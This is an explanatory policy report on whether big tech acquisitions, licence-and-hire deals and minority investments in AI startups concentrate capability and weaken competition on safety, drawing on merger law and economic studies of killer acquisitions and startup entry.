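# Do big tech acquisitions of AI startups concentrate capability and weaken competition on safety?

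## What counts as acquiring an AI startup, and how could it affect safety?

Large technology companies have been absorbing artificial intelligence (AI) startups for more than a decade. Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and the DeepMind team now builds Google's main AI models. In many recent deals, the large company instead hires a startup's founders and licenses its technology, or invests billions of dollars and leaves the startup to run itself. Competition authorities have begun to ask whether such deals remove rivals before they can grow. Some people also worry about the effect on AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing accidents, helping with misuse or escaping human control. If a few companies end up with most of the researchers and the best models, there may be fewer independent ideas about how to make AI safe, and less reason for anyone to be careful.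 Others expect concentration to improve safety, because they see the race between developers as the main danger.

The buyers are mostly Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, together called "big tech" here. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are frontier developers, meaning they build the most capable general-purpose models at a given time (frontier AI). Both began as startups and raised money from big tech, and they now buy startups themselves.

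### Three forms of deal

In a full purchase, the buyer acquires all of a startup's shares or assets and gains complete control, so it can set the budget, cancel a product or decide when a model is ready for release. It also gets the startup's technology and confidential information. Employees can still resign, so buyers often use contracts to keep them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce US merger law, studied a decade of smaller deals by big tech companies and found non-compete clauses for founders and key staff in more than three-quarters of them. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) repeats that finding and traces Google's current AI work back to DeepMind, which Google reportedly bought for over $500 million.

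In a licence-and-hire deal, or reverse acqui-hire, the buyer hires the startup's founders and core technical team and pays to license its technology, without buying its shares. The startup still owns the technology and, because the licence is generally non-exclusive, can license it to others. These deals grew out of the acqui-hire, a deal whose main purpose is to obtain a startup's staff. The law firm Torys writes in *US antitrust regulators concerned with "acqui-hiring" in the tech sector* (2026) that acqui-hires were once a way to salvage failed startups and have become a structure for multibillion-dollar transactions. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that the early ones often involved only a handful of engineers.

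Formally, the buyer in such a deal gains staff and the use of technology, but no control over the remaining company. The staff also bring knowledge that isn't listed in any licence, such as which experiments failed. The two federal merger enforcers, the FTC and the Department of Justice, wrote in the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) that some of these deals leave the startup "intact but not competitively viable".

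With a minority stake, the startup keeps its staff, its technology and its own management, and the investor takes part of the equity. How much else changes hands depends on the contract. FTC staff obtained internal documents about the investments of Microsoft in OpenAI ($13.75 billion by public reports), Amazon in Anthropic ($8 billion) and Google in Anthropic ($2.55 billion). The documents run to September 2024, so they describe the early years of these partnerships. They show that the investors, all of which sell cloud computing and develop AI models of their own, received a good deal besides equity:

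- At least one investor had a right to advance notice of the developer's important decisions.
- At least one partnership placed engineers from one company inside the other, and a company in the study described these people as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.
- At least one investor had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them.
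- Investors saw confidential figures on revenue, customers and future computing needs.

The developers received discounted computing power and committed to spend billions of dollars on their investors' cloud services. A minority stake can therefore transfer roughly as much technology and information as a purchase, while formal control stays with the startup. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic reportedly carried no voting rights, and Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024.

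### Merger review in outline

In merger review, a competition authority examines a deal and may clear it, set conditions or try to stop it. In the United States, two statutes with different functions govern the process.

Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids a company to acquire "the whole or any part" of another's stock or assets where the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly" (*Acquisition by one corporation of stock of another*, U.S. Code, 2024). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pre-Merger Review and Challenges Under the Clayton Act*, the government need only prove that harm to competition is likely, not that it is certain.

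The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires companies to report certain deals to the government before closing them. Until then, companies could complete a merger first and leave the government to sue afterwards, when critics said the merger was hard to undo, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026). The FTC adjusts the reporting thresholds each year in line with gross national product. Under the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026), companies generally have to report a deal only if it is worth more than $133.9 million. For deals worth up to $535.5 million, the reporting requirement also depends on the size of the parties. Big tech buyers are always large enough, so the question is usually whether the startup has at least $26.8 million in assets. Above $535.5 million,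 the parties' size no longer matters, though some exemptions still apply.

After filing, the parties must normally wait 30 days while the FTC or the Department of Justice takes charge of the case and decides whether to look further. If it does, it sends a "second request" for documents and data, and the parties cannot close the deal until they have substantially complied and waited again, usually for another 30 days. The agency can then drop the matter, negotiate conditions or "seek to stop the entire transaction" in federal court, according to the FTC's guide to the process. The Congressional Research Service cites a court's finding that 92 percent of reported deals prompt no investigation or request for more information.

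Reportable transactions make up only about 15 to 20 percent of US deal activity, so most deals never enter this process. Between 2010 and 2019, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft completed 616 transactions that they did not have to report, according to the study that FTC staff cite. Most were small, but 94 exceeded the size threshold and were not reportable for other reasons.

The FTC and the Department of Justice can sue over a deal of any size, reported or not, before or after it closes, though they rarely sue over completed ones. The duty to report therefore affects how early the government learns of a deal and whether it can act while the two companies are still separate. This matters for AI startups because two of the three deal forms can fall outside the HSR Act, which covers purchases of assets, voting shares and controlling interests in unincorporated businesses. Hiring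 people is none of these, and lawyers have generally treated a non-exclusive licence as falling outside the Act too, though an exclusive licence may count as an acquisition, according to the practice manual *Mergers and Acquisitions*. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) that the FTC had begun to examine whether some of these deals should have been notified. Minority investors can buy securities that carry no votes until they are converted into voting shares. The agencies complain that by the time of conversion, they would be reviewing a deal that had already removed a competitor.

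A deal that made AI more dangerous without lessening competition would not violate Section 7, so merger law can protect safety only to the extent that safety depends on competition.

### Safety competition

Developers compete on safety when they gain customers, staff or public trust by being safer or by showing that a different safety method works. An acquisition can weaken one of these two kinds of competition without weakening the other.

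Competition on safety includes pressure from customers and employees to be careful. A bank that fears embarrassment may choose the chatbot with the fewest failures, and a researcher who cares about safety may leave a careless employer for a better one. They can only apply this pressure if they have other companies to choose from.

The other part is variety. Nobody yet knows which methods will keep very capable AI systems under control, so it helps to have several groups try different ones and check each other's results. Variety depends on the number of independent research programmes, which may differ from the number of companies. An acquired laboratory that keeps its own agenda adds variety even though it no longer competes with its parent. Three rival companies that all use the same method add very little.

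Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, presents a mathematical model of the pressure to invest in safety. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The chatbot lowers each agency's costs, but the agency pays for any accidents when it misbehaves. Safety training reduces these accidents, with diminishing returns. An agency's cost per unit of output is *a* + *b*/*n*^*β*, where *n* is the effective amount of safety training data, *a* is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, *b* sets the size of the penalty for imperfect training, and *β* sets how quickly that penalty shrinks as data increases.

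Investing in safety lowers an agency's running costs and lets it take business from the others. With two agencies, a saving that raises the safer one's output by 2 units lowers its rival's by *γ*, a number between 0 and 1 that grows as their products become more alike. Because neither agency accounts for the other's loss, competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profits. The provider, however, may spend too little, because the fees it can negotiate do not capture the full benefit of a safer model.

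This is some support for the idea that rivalry makes firms careful, at least about errors that cost them money. But the rivals in Tsoy's main model are firms that *use* AI. The model has only one AI provider, the frontier developer, and leaves out catastrophic risks, so we can't infer from it what would happen if two frontier developers merged.

### Two chains of argument

The worry about acquisitions is a chain of four claims, and each must hold for the conclusion to follow:

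1. Deals with big tech remove independent AI developers, or stop startups from becoming serious rivals.
2. Talent and frontier capability end up in fewer companies.
3. With fewer companies, safety competition weakens: there is less pressure to be careful, and fewer safety methods get a trial.
4. Weaker safety competition makes serious harm from AI more likely.

The opposite argument can accept that deals remove developers and concentrate capability, but holds that this is, or at least can be, good for safety. A developer with many close rivals risks losing customers to someone less careful if it delays a release for more testing, a trade-off that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. With fewer rivals, the argument goes, developers have less reason to rush. A rich parent company can also pay for safety research that a startup living from one funding round to the next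 cannot afford, and regulators can watch a few large laboratories more closely than dozens of small ones.

So evidence about the first two claims can show how much the deals matter, but not whether they help or hurt safety. That depends on how having fewer competitors affects developers' behaviour.

Whether a deal removes an independent developer depends on what would have happened to the startup and the market without it. The deal removed little if the startup was about to run out of money, but if it had customers, funding and a competitive model, the deal may have removed a nascent competitor, a young firm that might become a serious rival. The useful evidence is the startup's finances beforehand, what happened to the remaining company and the buyer's documents about its motives. Ferguson told MLex that AI companies are more likely to buy technology to improve their own products than to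 eliminate a rival, but that the FTC was ready to act on documents showing otherwise. Minority stakes are harder to classify because they can help developers stay independent or create new ones. Cheap computing power may keep a developer independent for longer, and one deal in the FTC staff's study might have added a developer, since the investor saw its stake as a "bridge" to becoming a significant model developer itself.

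Measuring how the deals affect talent and capability requires knowing where leading researchers work before and after them, and which companies hold the best models. It is hard to separate the effect of the deals from everything else that favours large companies. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected the market for the most advanced models to be highly concentrated anyway, because training a model is expensive and each further use costs little. They also noted that experts take years to train, so a new entrant has to hire some of its staff from the market leaders. A deal that moves a whole team to one of those leaders could therefore make entry harder. Acqui-hires can also waste talent without reducing competition in the product market. In the model that Benkert, Letina and Liu (2023) present in *Startup Acquisitions*, the harm from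 acqui-hires comes from putting skilled people in the wrong place.

The effect of fewer competitors on caution is harder to observe. The best evidence would be a comparison of testing time, safety spending and the range of safety research before and after a rival disappeared. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market existed as of January 2025. The report notes that competitive markets can reward risk-taking, but that a company can also lose its users' trust if it releases a system recklessly.

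The claim about rich parents needs its own evidence, chiefly on what happened to safety teams and their budgets after a deal, because a parent can spend its resources on making models more capable instead. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), a theoretical paper, examines how making computing power cheaper for competing developers affects safety. The effect depends on whether safety or performance improves faster with more computing power. A subsidy large enough to discourage a rival from risky competition can raise safety, but helping a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival can often do harm. A big tech parent takes a similar risk when it gives a careful startup cheap computing power.

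The final step is from safety competition to actual harm. Customers can reward a developer for safety only where they can see it, and they have most reason to do so when they would suffer the harm themselves. Many harms from AI fall on other people, such as the victims of fake intimate images, and a developer may lose no sales over them. Evidence on this step would have to link developers' practices to later harms, through incident records or tests of whether particular safeguards work. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted similar safety measures, but evidence on their long-term effectiveness is limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

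## What does research on other industries show about buying up young rivals?

Most AI deals are too recent for anyone to know whether they removed a future rival, but economists have studied older purchases of startups, mainly in the drug and software industries. Some track what happens to a startup's product after a large company buys it. Others ask whether the prospect of a buyout makes people more or less willing to found and fund startups.

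### Why a company might buy a product and shelve it

An incumbent, a company that already sells an established product, can profit from buying a competing product and then abandoning it. Suppose an incumbent earns $100 million as long as it has no rival. A startup has a half-finished competing product that will cost another $15 million to complete. If the startup launches it, the startup will earn $30 million and the incumbent's earnings will fall to $40 million. An incumbent that owned and sold both products would earn $110 million.

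| What happens | Incumbent gets | Startup's owners get |
|---|---|---|
| Startup completes and launches the product | 40 | 30 − 15 = 15 |
| Incumbent buys the startup and completes the product | 110 − 15 = 95, minus the purchase price | The purchase price |
| Incumbent buys the startup and shelves the product | 100, minus the purchase price | The purchase price |

Once the incumbent owns the project, finishing it would cost 15 but raise earnings by only 10, because many of the new product's customers would otherwise have bought the incumbent's existing product. So the incumbent shelves it. The startup had no older product to protect, so it would have gained 30 by spending the same 15.

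The purchase still makes sense for the incumbent. It earns 100 without the startup as a competitor and 40 with it, so it can pay up to 60 for a startup worth 15 to its owners. Any price between 15 and 60 leaves both sides better off. Customers lose because they never get the new product and the old one faces no price competition.

Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer acquisitions*, gave this kind of purchase its name and worked out when it pays. In their model, whoever owns a project completes it if

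*ρ*Δ − *k* ≥ *L*

where *ρ* is the probability of success, Δ is the extra profit that success would bring the owner, *k* is the remaining development cost and *L* is what the owner could get by selling off the remains. In the example, Δ is 30 for the startup but 10 for the incumbent. Economists call this difference the replacement effect, which Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Buying the startup in order to shelve its product is then worthwhile if

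*ρ*(100 − 40) ≥ *ρ* × 30 − *k* − *L*

where *ρ* is now the startup's own chance of success. The left side is the profit that the incumbent expects to protect. The right side is the amount by which the startup's stand-alone value, which the incumbent has to pay, exceeds the scrap value of the project. If success is certain and the scrap value is zero, the condition is 60 ≥ 15.

Whether the incumbent shelves the product depends on the remaining cost of development. With these numbers, it does so only if completing the product costs between 10 and 30. Above 30, the startup would have given up anyway. Below 10, the incumbent would complete the product itself, but the purchase would still have harmed competition by removing a rival, and the incumbent could charge more for both products.

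An incumbent may still shelve the product even if it is better than the startup at developing it. If the startup had only an 80 percent chance of success and the incumbent was certain to succeed, the incumbent would still be spending 15 to gain 10. Existing competition weakens the motive to shelve, because a new product takes customers from many companies and the buyer bears only part of the loss. With several incumbents, each would also prefer that another one paid to remove the startup, but in the model the chance that at least one of them buys it still rises with the number of possible buyers.

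Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the theory with Questcor, a drug company that had a US monopoly on a type of hormone drug used to treat infantile spasms and other conditions. In 2013, Questcor bought the US rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not develop it. The FTC alleged that the purchase had "thwarted a nascent challenge" to the monopoly.

### Evidence from drug development

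Drug development is a good place to test the theory because projects pass through standard stages and databases record their progress regardless of owner. Cunningham and colleagues followed 16,015 projects that 4,637 companies began between 1989 and 2010. In about 22 percent of cases, another company later bought the firm that started the project.

A purchase counted as overlapping if the buyer already had, or was developing, a drug that treated the same disease through the same biological mechanism. This narrow definition excludes two blood pressure drugs that work differently, since doctors might prescribe them together or to different patients. Just under a quarter of the acquired projects overlapped in this way.

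The paper then compared overlapping with non-overlapping purchases, before and after the deal. If takeovers are simply disruptive, both kinds of project should suffer. The comparison adjusted for a project's age, disease and mechanism, and for fixed differences between individual projects. The two groups had developed at similar rates before the purchase. Afterwards, overlapping projects were 23.4 percent less likely to show any development activity in a given year, at an adjusted rate of 13.4 percent against 17.5 percent for non-overlapping projects. Most of this gap came from projects that stopped for good straight after the deal, rather than from slower work.

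Two further patterns fit the theory. The drop occurred mainly where few existing drugs competed, and it was smaller when the buyer's own patent was close to expiring, though the patent result comes from a small sample. Overlapping purchases, unlike other purchases, were also unusually common just below the deal size at which the HSR Act required companies to notify the government. Among all purchases just below that threshold, 1.8 percent of projects reached the market, compared with 9.1 percent just above it. There was no comparable difference around a made-up threshold, so slightly smaller deals don't seem to involve much worse drugs in general.

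None of this identifies which particular deals were killer acquisitions. To estimate their share, the authors assume that overlapping purchases are a mixture of two types. Killer acquisitions have no chance of further development, and the rest develop at the same 17.5 percent rate as non-overlapping purchases. If *ν* is the share of killers, then

13.4 = *ν* × 0 + (1 − *ν*) × 17.5

which gives *ν* = 23.4 percent of overlapping purchases. Since 22.7 percent of acquired projects overlapped, killer acquisitions come to about 5.3 percent of all purchases. If the harmless purchases instead develop at the 19.9 percent rate of projects that nobody bought, the share rises to 7.4 percent. The authors put this at 46 to 63 deals a year and regard it as conservative, because some killers may keep a project going for a while and because genuine benefits from combining similar projects would hide part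 of the effect.

Probably fewer than one in ten drug company purchases were killer acquisitions, but among purchases of close competitors the share was between a quarter and a third. The second figure seems more useful for judging a deal between companies that clearly compete.

Another explanation is that buyers wanted the startup's science or scientists and had better uses for them. Cunningham and colleagues found little sign of this. Only 22 percent of the targets' inventors moved to the buyer, and those who did filed about 30 percent fewer patents over the next five years than before. The buyers' new drugs were no more chemically similar to the acquired ones than their earlier drugs had been. Buyers also weren't just picking the best projects from a large portfolio, since the drop in development was at least as large when the target had only one drug. However, Cunningham and colleagues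 note that redeploying technology and staff is likely to be more common in tech than in pharmaceuticals.

The legal scholar Jonathan Barnett is unconvinced that regulators should base policy on these results. *"Killer Acquisitions" Reexamined* (Barnett, 2023) describes the support for the theory as ambiguous evidence from a small portion of drug acquisitions, together with theoretical models of information technology markets. Barnett seems right about scope, since a study of drugs cannot show how often software companies do the same thing. But the drug study is still reasonably strong evidence that the motive exists and that some companies act on it. It would be hard to find another single explanation for the timing of the drop, its concentration in markets with little competition and the bunching below the reporting threshold.

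### What happened to the products that big tech bought

Digital products can't be matched by disease and mechanism, as drugs can, so it is harder to tell which ones compete. Researchers have mostly checked whether a startup's product is still on sale after the acquisition. They have studied five of the big tech companies, but not Nvidia.

Gautier and Lamesch (2021), in *Mergers in the digital economy*, examined 175 acquisitions from 2015 to 2017. In over 60 percent of cases, the buyer stopped supplying, maintaining or upgrading the product under its original brand name. Buyers were more likely to do this with products from younger companies and products in their own main areas of business.

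*Big Tech Acquisitions and Product Discontinuation* (Gautier and Maitry, 2024) extended the list to 329 acquisitions up to 2021 and classified the outcomes in more detail. The researchers checked each startup's website, then app stores, news reports and professional networks. About 28 percent of the companies still offered products under their own brand, and another 6 percent had moved their products into the buyer's range. In 45.5 percent of cases the product had disappeared without an announcement, and in 12 percent one of the companies had announced its end. The researchers could not trace the rest.

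Bottan and Gautier (2025), in *Tech Giants and Startup Acquisitions*, compiled data on 362 acquisitions from 2015 to 2023 and updated the outcomes for the 327 that took place by 2021. In the updated data, buyers had moved more of the surviving products into their own ranges, but the overall results were similar, and about 61 percent of the products were gone.

This is much higher than the drug study's 5 to 7 percent, but it includes every product that vanished, for any reason. The drug figure is an estimate of only the purchases made in order to stop a product.

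A product can disappear because it failed, which is common among young companies whoever owns them, or because the buyer wanted the technology and staff behind it. Google was expanding its work on virtual and augmented reality when it bought Eyefluence in 2016, and the startup's technology and staff reportedly joined that effort. Eyefluence no longer sells anything, so Bottan and Gautier class it as "not active". Gautier and Maitry do the same with a startup whose staff announce that they have joined one of the buyer's teams, and with a product that the buyer has absorbed into a larger cloud service. In such cases, the technology may be reaching more people than before, even though the startup is gone.

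Patent records provide some direct evidence that buyers absorb startups' technology. De Barsy and Gautier (2024), in *Big Tech Acquisitions and Innovation*, used citations to a startup's patents as a sign that the buyer was building on its technology. They found that the buyer's work on that technology increased after an acquisition, but only temporarily. The increase suggests that buyers did not simply shelve what they bought. Patents are a limited guide to software, though, since much of a startup's knowledge may be in its code or its employees' heads.

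To find likely killer acquisitions, Bottan and Gautier started with the 40 products whose shutdown a company had announced by 2024. A purchase looked suspicious if the buyer had a similar product of its own and shut down the startup's product soon after the deal. They found enough information on 36 products. Fifteen of these ended in the same calendar year as the purchase, and the buyer had its own alternative to 6 of them. Another 6 ended a year later, and the buyer had an alternative to 3 of those. In total, 9 of the 327 acquisitions looked suspicious, or just under 3 percent.

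Even those nine may have innocent explanations. In 2020 Apple bought Fleetsmith, which helped businesses manage their Apple devices. It closed the service two years later and suggested that customers switch to alternatives, including Apple's own. Apple may have been removing a competitor, or it may have moved the best parts of Fleetsmith into its own service and seen no point in maintaining two similar ones.

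But the screen could also miss many killer acquisitions, because it leaves out the 156 products that disappeared without an announcement. A company that buys a rival to shut it down has little reason to announce it, and an unfinished product has no customers to notify. In the drug data, too, companies reported ending only 14 percent of the projects, and Cunningham and colleagues had to infer most terminations from inactivity. The digital evidence therefore doesn't give a reliable count of killer acquisitions, which could be too high or too low.

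A regression by Gautier and Maitry is slightly more suggestive. Announced shutdowns were more likely when the startup worked in the buyer's main line of business, as the theory predicts. But this result is based on only 40 shutdowns, and a company may also have more duplicate products to shut down in its main business. When Gautier and Maitry also counted products that disappeared without an announcement, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

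Ivaldi, Petit and Unekbas (2024), in *Killer Acquisitions: Evidence from European Merger Cases*, looked instead at competition after the deal. They used financial disclosures to follow companies involved in information and communication technology mergers that the European Commission had reviewed. They concluded that in no case did the target's products disappear, competitors weaken, or entry and innovation decline. They also point out that a discontinued product does not by itself show that competition suffered, which is a fair criticism of simple survival counts. But regulators review only a few of big tech's acquisitions, mostly the large ones, so we can learn little from this sample about the small startups whose products disappear most often.

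### The newer evidence on AI startups

The study closest to AI is a second paper from the same research programme, *Trends in Big Tech's acquisition strategies* (Bottan and Gautier, 2025). It identifies 56 AI companies that the same five buyers acquired between 2015 and 2021, and compares them with acquisitions in all industries.

| What happened to the product | AI companies (56) | All industries (327) |
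|---|---|---|
| Still sold under its own brand | 7 (13%) | 61 (19%) |
| Still sold, through the buyer's website | 3 (5%) | 38 (12%) |
| Disappeared without an announcement | 41 (73%) | 156 (48%) |
| Buyer announced its end | 5 (9%) | 43 (13%) |
| Unknown | 0 | 29 (9%) |

The buyers discontinued 82 percent of the AI products, compared with 61 percent of products in all industries. Part of the gap comes from the 29 companies that the researchers could not trace. Without them, the figure for all industries would be about 67 percent.

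Bottan and Gautier think that buyers of AI companies mostly wanted technology or talent. They add that AI startups may also have been more likely to fail because the field was so new. The table fits both explanations. Nearly all of the difference is in products that vanished silently, as we would expect if the team had moved to a new employer and stopped selling its old product, or if the product had never worked very well.

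The same paper covers 347 acquisitions from January 2015 to July 2025, a separate dataset from the earlier 362. Big tech bought 153 companies from 2015 to 2017, but only 47 from 2022 onwards. Purchases of startups, which the paper defines as companies no more than three years old with at most 50 employees, fell from 62 to 5. AI companies' share of the total rose from 18 to 29 percent, but only because purchases in other fields fell faster.

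This decline in purchases could mean that big tech has become less interested in young companies, or more worried about competition authorities, as the authors suggest. Some deals may also have taken other forms, such as licence-and-hire deals and minority stakes, which a list of acquisitions would normally leave out. The decline therefore doesn't show that big tech is absorbing fewer AI startups. The dataset also excludes purchases by the buyers' subsidiaries.

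The 56 AI deals all predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Many of the startups made components such as speech recognition or image analysis, which a buyer could add to a phone or a cloud service. We can't learn much from these deals about what happens to a company that trains its own frontier models.

### Does the hope of a buyout attract startups or deter them?

The prospect of a sale also affects whether anyone founds or funds a startup in the first place. Founders and investors in young technology companies mostly get their money out by selling to another company. Barnett reports that acquisitions, rather than stock market listings, accounted for an average of 92 percent of annual exits by US startups with venture capital between 2004 and 2019. Of about 12,000 such companies, 36 percent never reached an exit and 42 percent reached one at a loss, so venture funds depend on a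 few very good sales. Barnett argues that even a modest increase in the risk of losing one of those sales could lead them to invest elsewhere.

In the earlier example, suppose it costs founders and investors 10 to develop the half-finished product. On its own, the startup would then be worth 15, so starting it is just about worthwhile. If the incumbent can buy it, the price will be somewhere between 15 and 60, or 37.5 if the two sides split the gain evenly. The prospect of such a sale would attract investors to some projects that could never have paid for themselves, which economists sometimes call entry for buyout. Killer acquisitions could then be good for innovation overall, if enough of the extra startups succeed. Cunningham and colleagues accept this possibility, citing work by Letina and co-authors among others, and call the total effect on welfare ambiguous. They note that the extra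 entry depends on startups receiving more than their stand-alone value. They also suspect that the hope of a sale would encourage founders to copy existing products instead of developing new ones.

Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales (2020), in *Kill Zone*, explain how the prospect of a buyout might instead discourage entry. They model digital platforms, which become more useful as more people join. In the paper's first version, app designers decide whether to adapt their apps to a new and better platform. If they expect the incumbent to buy it soon, they gain little from adapting, so fewer do, and the new platform attracts fewer customers. In a later version, the customers themselves hold back because switching is a nuisance and they expect the incumbent's product to include the new features soon.

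Either way, the startup has fewer customers than it would have if nobody expected a sale, so it is worth less on its own and the incumbent can buy it for less. Suppose waiting customers reduce the startup's earnings in the example from 30 to 20. Its stand-alone value falls from 15 to 5, and investors who expect a price close to that value won't spend 10 to create it, even though the incumbent hasn't copied the startup or cut its own prices.

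The two theories therefore disagree largely about the sale price. The hope of a buyout attracts startups if they can bargain for a good share of what the incumbent gains, but deters them if the expectation of a sale weakens their position enough beforehand. Several interested buyers would help the startup, while strong network effects or high switching costs would hurt it.

Kamepalli and colleagues also found that venture investment fell in the areas where Facebook and Google had made major software acquisitions. Their sample included only seven companies acquired between 2016 and 2018, according to *Killers on the road of emerging start-ups* by Koski, Kässi and Braesemann. Investors losing interest in just one or two of those areas for other reasons would be enough to change the result.

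Koski and colleagues ran a much larger test. Using data on startups in 744 product categories from 2002 to 2021, they compared categories where one of six technology companies (the usual five and IBM) had made a first acquisition with similar categories where none had. In the five years after the first acquisition, the difference between the two groups' rates of new entry fell by over 20 percent in both the United States and the European Union. The difference in venture funding also fell, by 56 percent in the EU.

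It is less clear that the purchases caused this. Before the first purchase, the US categories where the technology companies bought startups had more entry and much more venture funding than the comparison group. Afterwards, these differences gradually shrank, which might happen if large companies tend to buy into a field near its peak. The researchers tried to rule this out by matching categories on recent growth and broad industry, and they consider the earlier trends similar enough. But in all four versions of their US estimates, the funding gap was already narrowing slightly between three and two years before the first purchase, though this could easily be due to chance.

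Koski and colleagues also offer an explanation that would reverse the usual interpretation. Investors may have funded startups in the hope that a technology giant would buy one of them, then cut funding to the others once it had chosen, because those had lost their most likely buyer. A fall in investment after an acquisition would then suggest that the hope of a buyout had attracted startups beforehand. This is hard to distinguish from a kill zone using data on what happens after a purchase.

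Koski and colleagues summarize other studies, whose results are mixed. Gugler and co-authors (2025) found less startup entry and less venture funding after big tech acquisitions. Prado and Bauer (2022) found that venture funding rose after such acquisitions but that the increase faded within a few quarters. Both results could be true if an acquisition first draws attention to a field and later puts people off. Eisfeld (2024) found that the opportunity to sell encouraged entry in software markets but made the entrants less diverse.

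Barnett's main evidence against a kill zone is the growth of venture capital as a whole. Annual venture investment in US startups rose from almost $23 billion in 2005 to $133.4 billion in 2019, while big tech was rapidly buying companies. This makes it hard to believe that acquisitions were cutting off startup funding in general. But it doesn't rule out a shortage of funding close to the large platforms, because investors could have moved their money elsewhere. Venture funding also doesn't always track the number of new companies. In the data that Koski and colleagues used, funding grew by over 25 percent a year on average, but the number of new companies peaked in 2015 and then declined.

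The evidence leans towards fewer companies entering a field several years after big tech buys into it, but the cause is uncertain. The evidence is stronger that many startups depend on the possibility of a sale, so a general ban on acquisitions would probably reduce the number of new companies.

### What carries over to AI

A killer acquisition requires a product that competes with the buyer's own. Researchers can identify competing drugs by looking up the disease each one treats and its mechanism. General-purpose AI models are harder to classify because the same model can write software, summarize contracts and tutor schoolchildren. By a broad definition, such a model competes with every other large model and many specialized products, but by a narrow one, two models that are good at different tasks may hardly compete. Startups can also change direction quickly. One that sells a coding assistant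 built on another company's model looks like that company's customer, but it might train its own model a year later. To apply the drug study's test to AI, a competition authority would first have to decide which of these cases count as overlap.

The theory's other conditions vary from deal to deal. A buyer has more reason to shelve a product that is expensive to complete, and frontier models are expensive to train. But the motive weakens when the buyer already has strong competitors. A cloud company that shelved a promising model would give up a possible advantage over its competitors, and it would share with them the benefit of having one fewer rival. The incentive would be stronger in a narrower market that one company dominates, such as the market for a particular type of chip or software tool.

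An AI product is also harder to keep off the market than a drug. A company that owns a drug's patents can stop anyone else from making it for years, but AI researchers can leave and rebuild much of what they made, unless contracts or large pay packages hold them back. Gautier and Maitry cite the economist Luís Cabral's argument that intellectual property rights are poorly defined in digital industries and imitation is fairly easy, so buying a company may be the most efficient way to transfer its technology. For these reasons, a buyer is more likely to absorb an AI startup than to shut it down. The drug study found that few inventors moved to the buyer, whereas licence-and-hire deals are designed to move staff to the buyer.

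However, absorbing a startup can concentrate AI capability more than shelving its product does. Both remove an independent competitor, but absorption also makes one of the largest companies more capable, whereas nobody gains the technology of a shelved product. A deal that was not a killer acquisition may therefore still be harmful.

In a model by Motta and Peitz, which Gautier and Lamesch describe, the effect of an acquisition depends on whether the startup can afford to finish its project. If it can't, a large buyer can bring to market a product that would otherwise have been abandoned, but if the startup has enough money, the purchase only reduces competition. Frontier AI fits the first case better than most software does, because a good team may still be unable to afford the computing power for its next model. But we can't determine which case a given AI company fits from averages of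 older software deals.

The research on entry may bear more directly on safety. Founders who hope to sell to a large company have a reason to build something that fits its existing products. Eisfeld's finding that software entrants became less diverse is consistent with this, as is a model by Bryan and Hovenkamp in which startups steer their research towards improving the market leader's technology. If AI founders behave this way, the hope of a buyout could increase the number of startups while reducing the variety of methods they try. A startup with a safety technique for the kind of model that big tech already sells would be easy to sell, but one that wanted to replace that kind of model with a safer design would have fewer obvious buyers. The researchers who measured entry did not look at whether investors were funding the first kind of startup or the second.

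## How does a licence-and-hire deal work, and what became of the startups?

Since early 2024, big tech companies have used licence-and-hire deals to take over the teams of several well-known AI startups. In *Mergers & Cooptive Acquisitions*, Kazimirov (2025) examines three 2024 deals and asks whether the buyers wanted the startups' engineers or to stop the startups from becoming rivals.

### The steps of a deal

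The buyer pays the startup for a licence and offers jobs to the people it wants. The startup then passes most of the money to its investors. In some deals, the buyer also takes a stake in the remaining company.

The licence lets the buyer use the startup's models, software or chip designs, and protects the buyer from a lawsuit if its new employees rebuild something they made at the startup. But Kazimirov thinks the buyers in the 2024 deals had little interest in the technology and used the licence mainly to pay off the startups' investors. AI models go out of date quickly, and a buyer that has hired the people who built one can have them build a better one.

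The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the startup can also license its model to the buyer's competitors. But those competitors gain little from a model if the people who could improve it have left. Kazimirov concludes that these licences did not exclude anyone, but shouldn't count as a benefit of the deals.

Buyers usually make these deals to hire the startup's staff. The buyer gets engineers who are used to working together, without moving its own engineers off other products. It can choose whom to hire, whereas buying the startup would mean taking on the rest of its employees, its contracts and its legal disputes. A licence-and-hire deal also tends to be quicker, because a purchase involves more disclosure and more negotiation over who bears which risks, and may require a merger filing. The departing staff generally receive shares in the buyer, so for them the result is much like a sale.

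A licence-and-hire deal needs to provide a payout for investors because their shares would lose much of their value when the team left, and because they often have enough power on the startup's board to block the deal. In a purchase, the buyer pays the shareholders directly. In a licence-and-hire deal, it pays the startup, which can distribute the money or use it to buy back shares. Investors who keep their shares also keep a claim on the remaining company's future earnings.

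The staff left behind are in the weakest position. They keep their jobs, and some receive cash for their shares, but their company has lost its leaders or the people who understood its technology best. In a shorter article on the same research, Kazimirov describes them as abandoned in "a lingering entity with an uncertain future". Kazimirov suggests that founders and employees agree in advance not to accept such a deal without a workable plan for the remaining company. The agreement wouldn't be legally binding, but founders who ignored it might struggle to recruit for their next startup.

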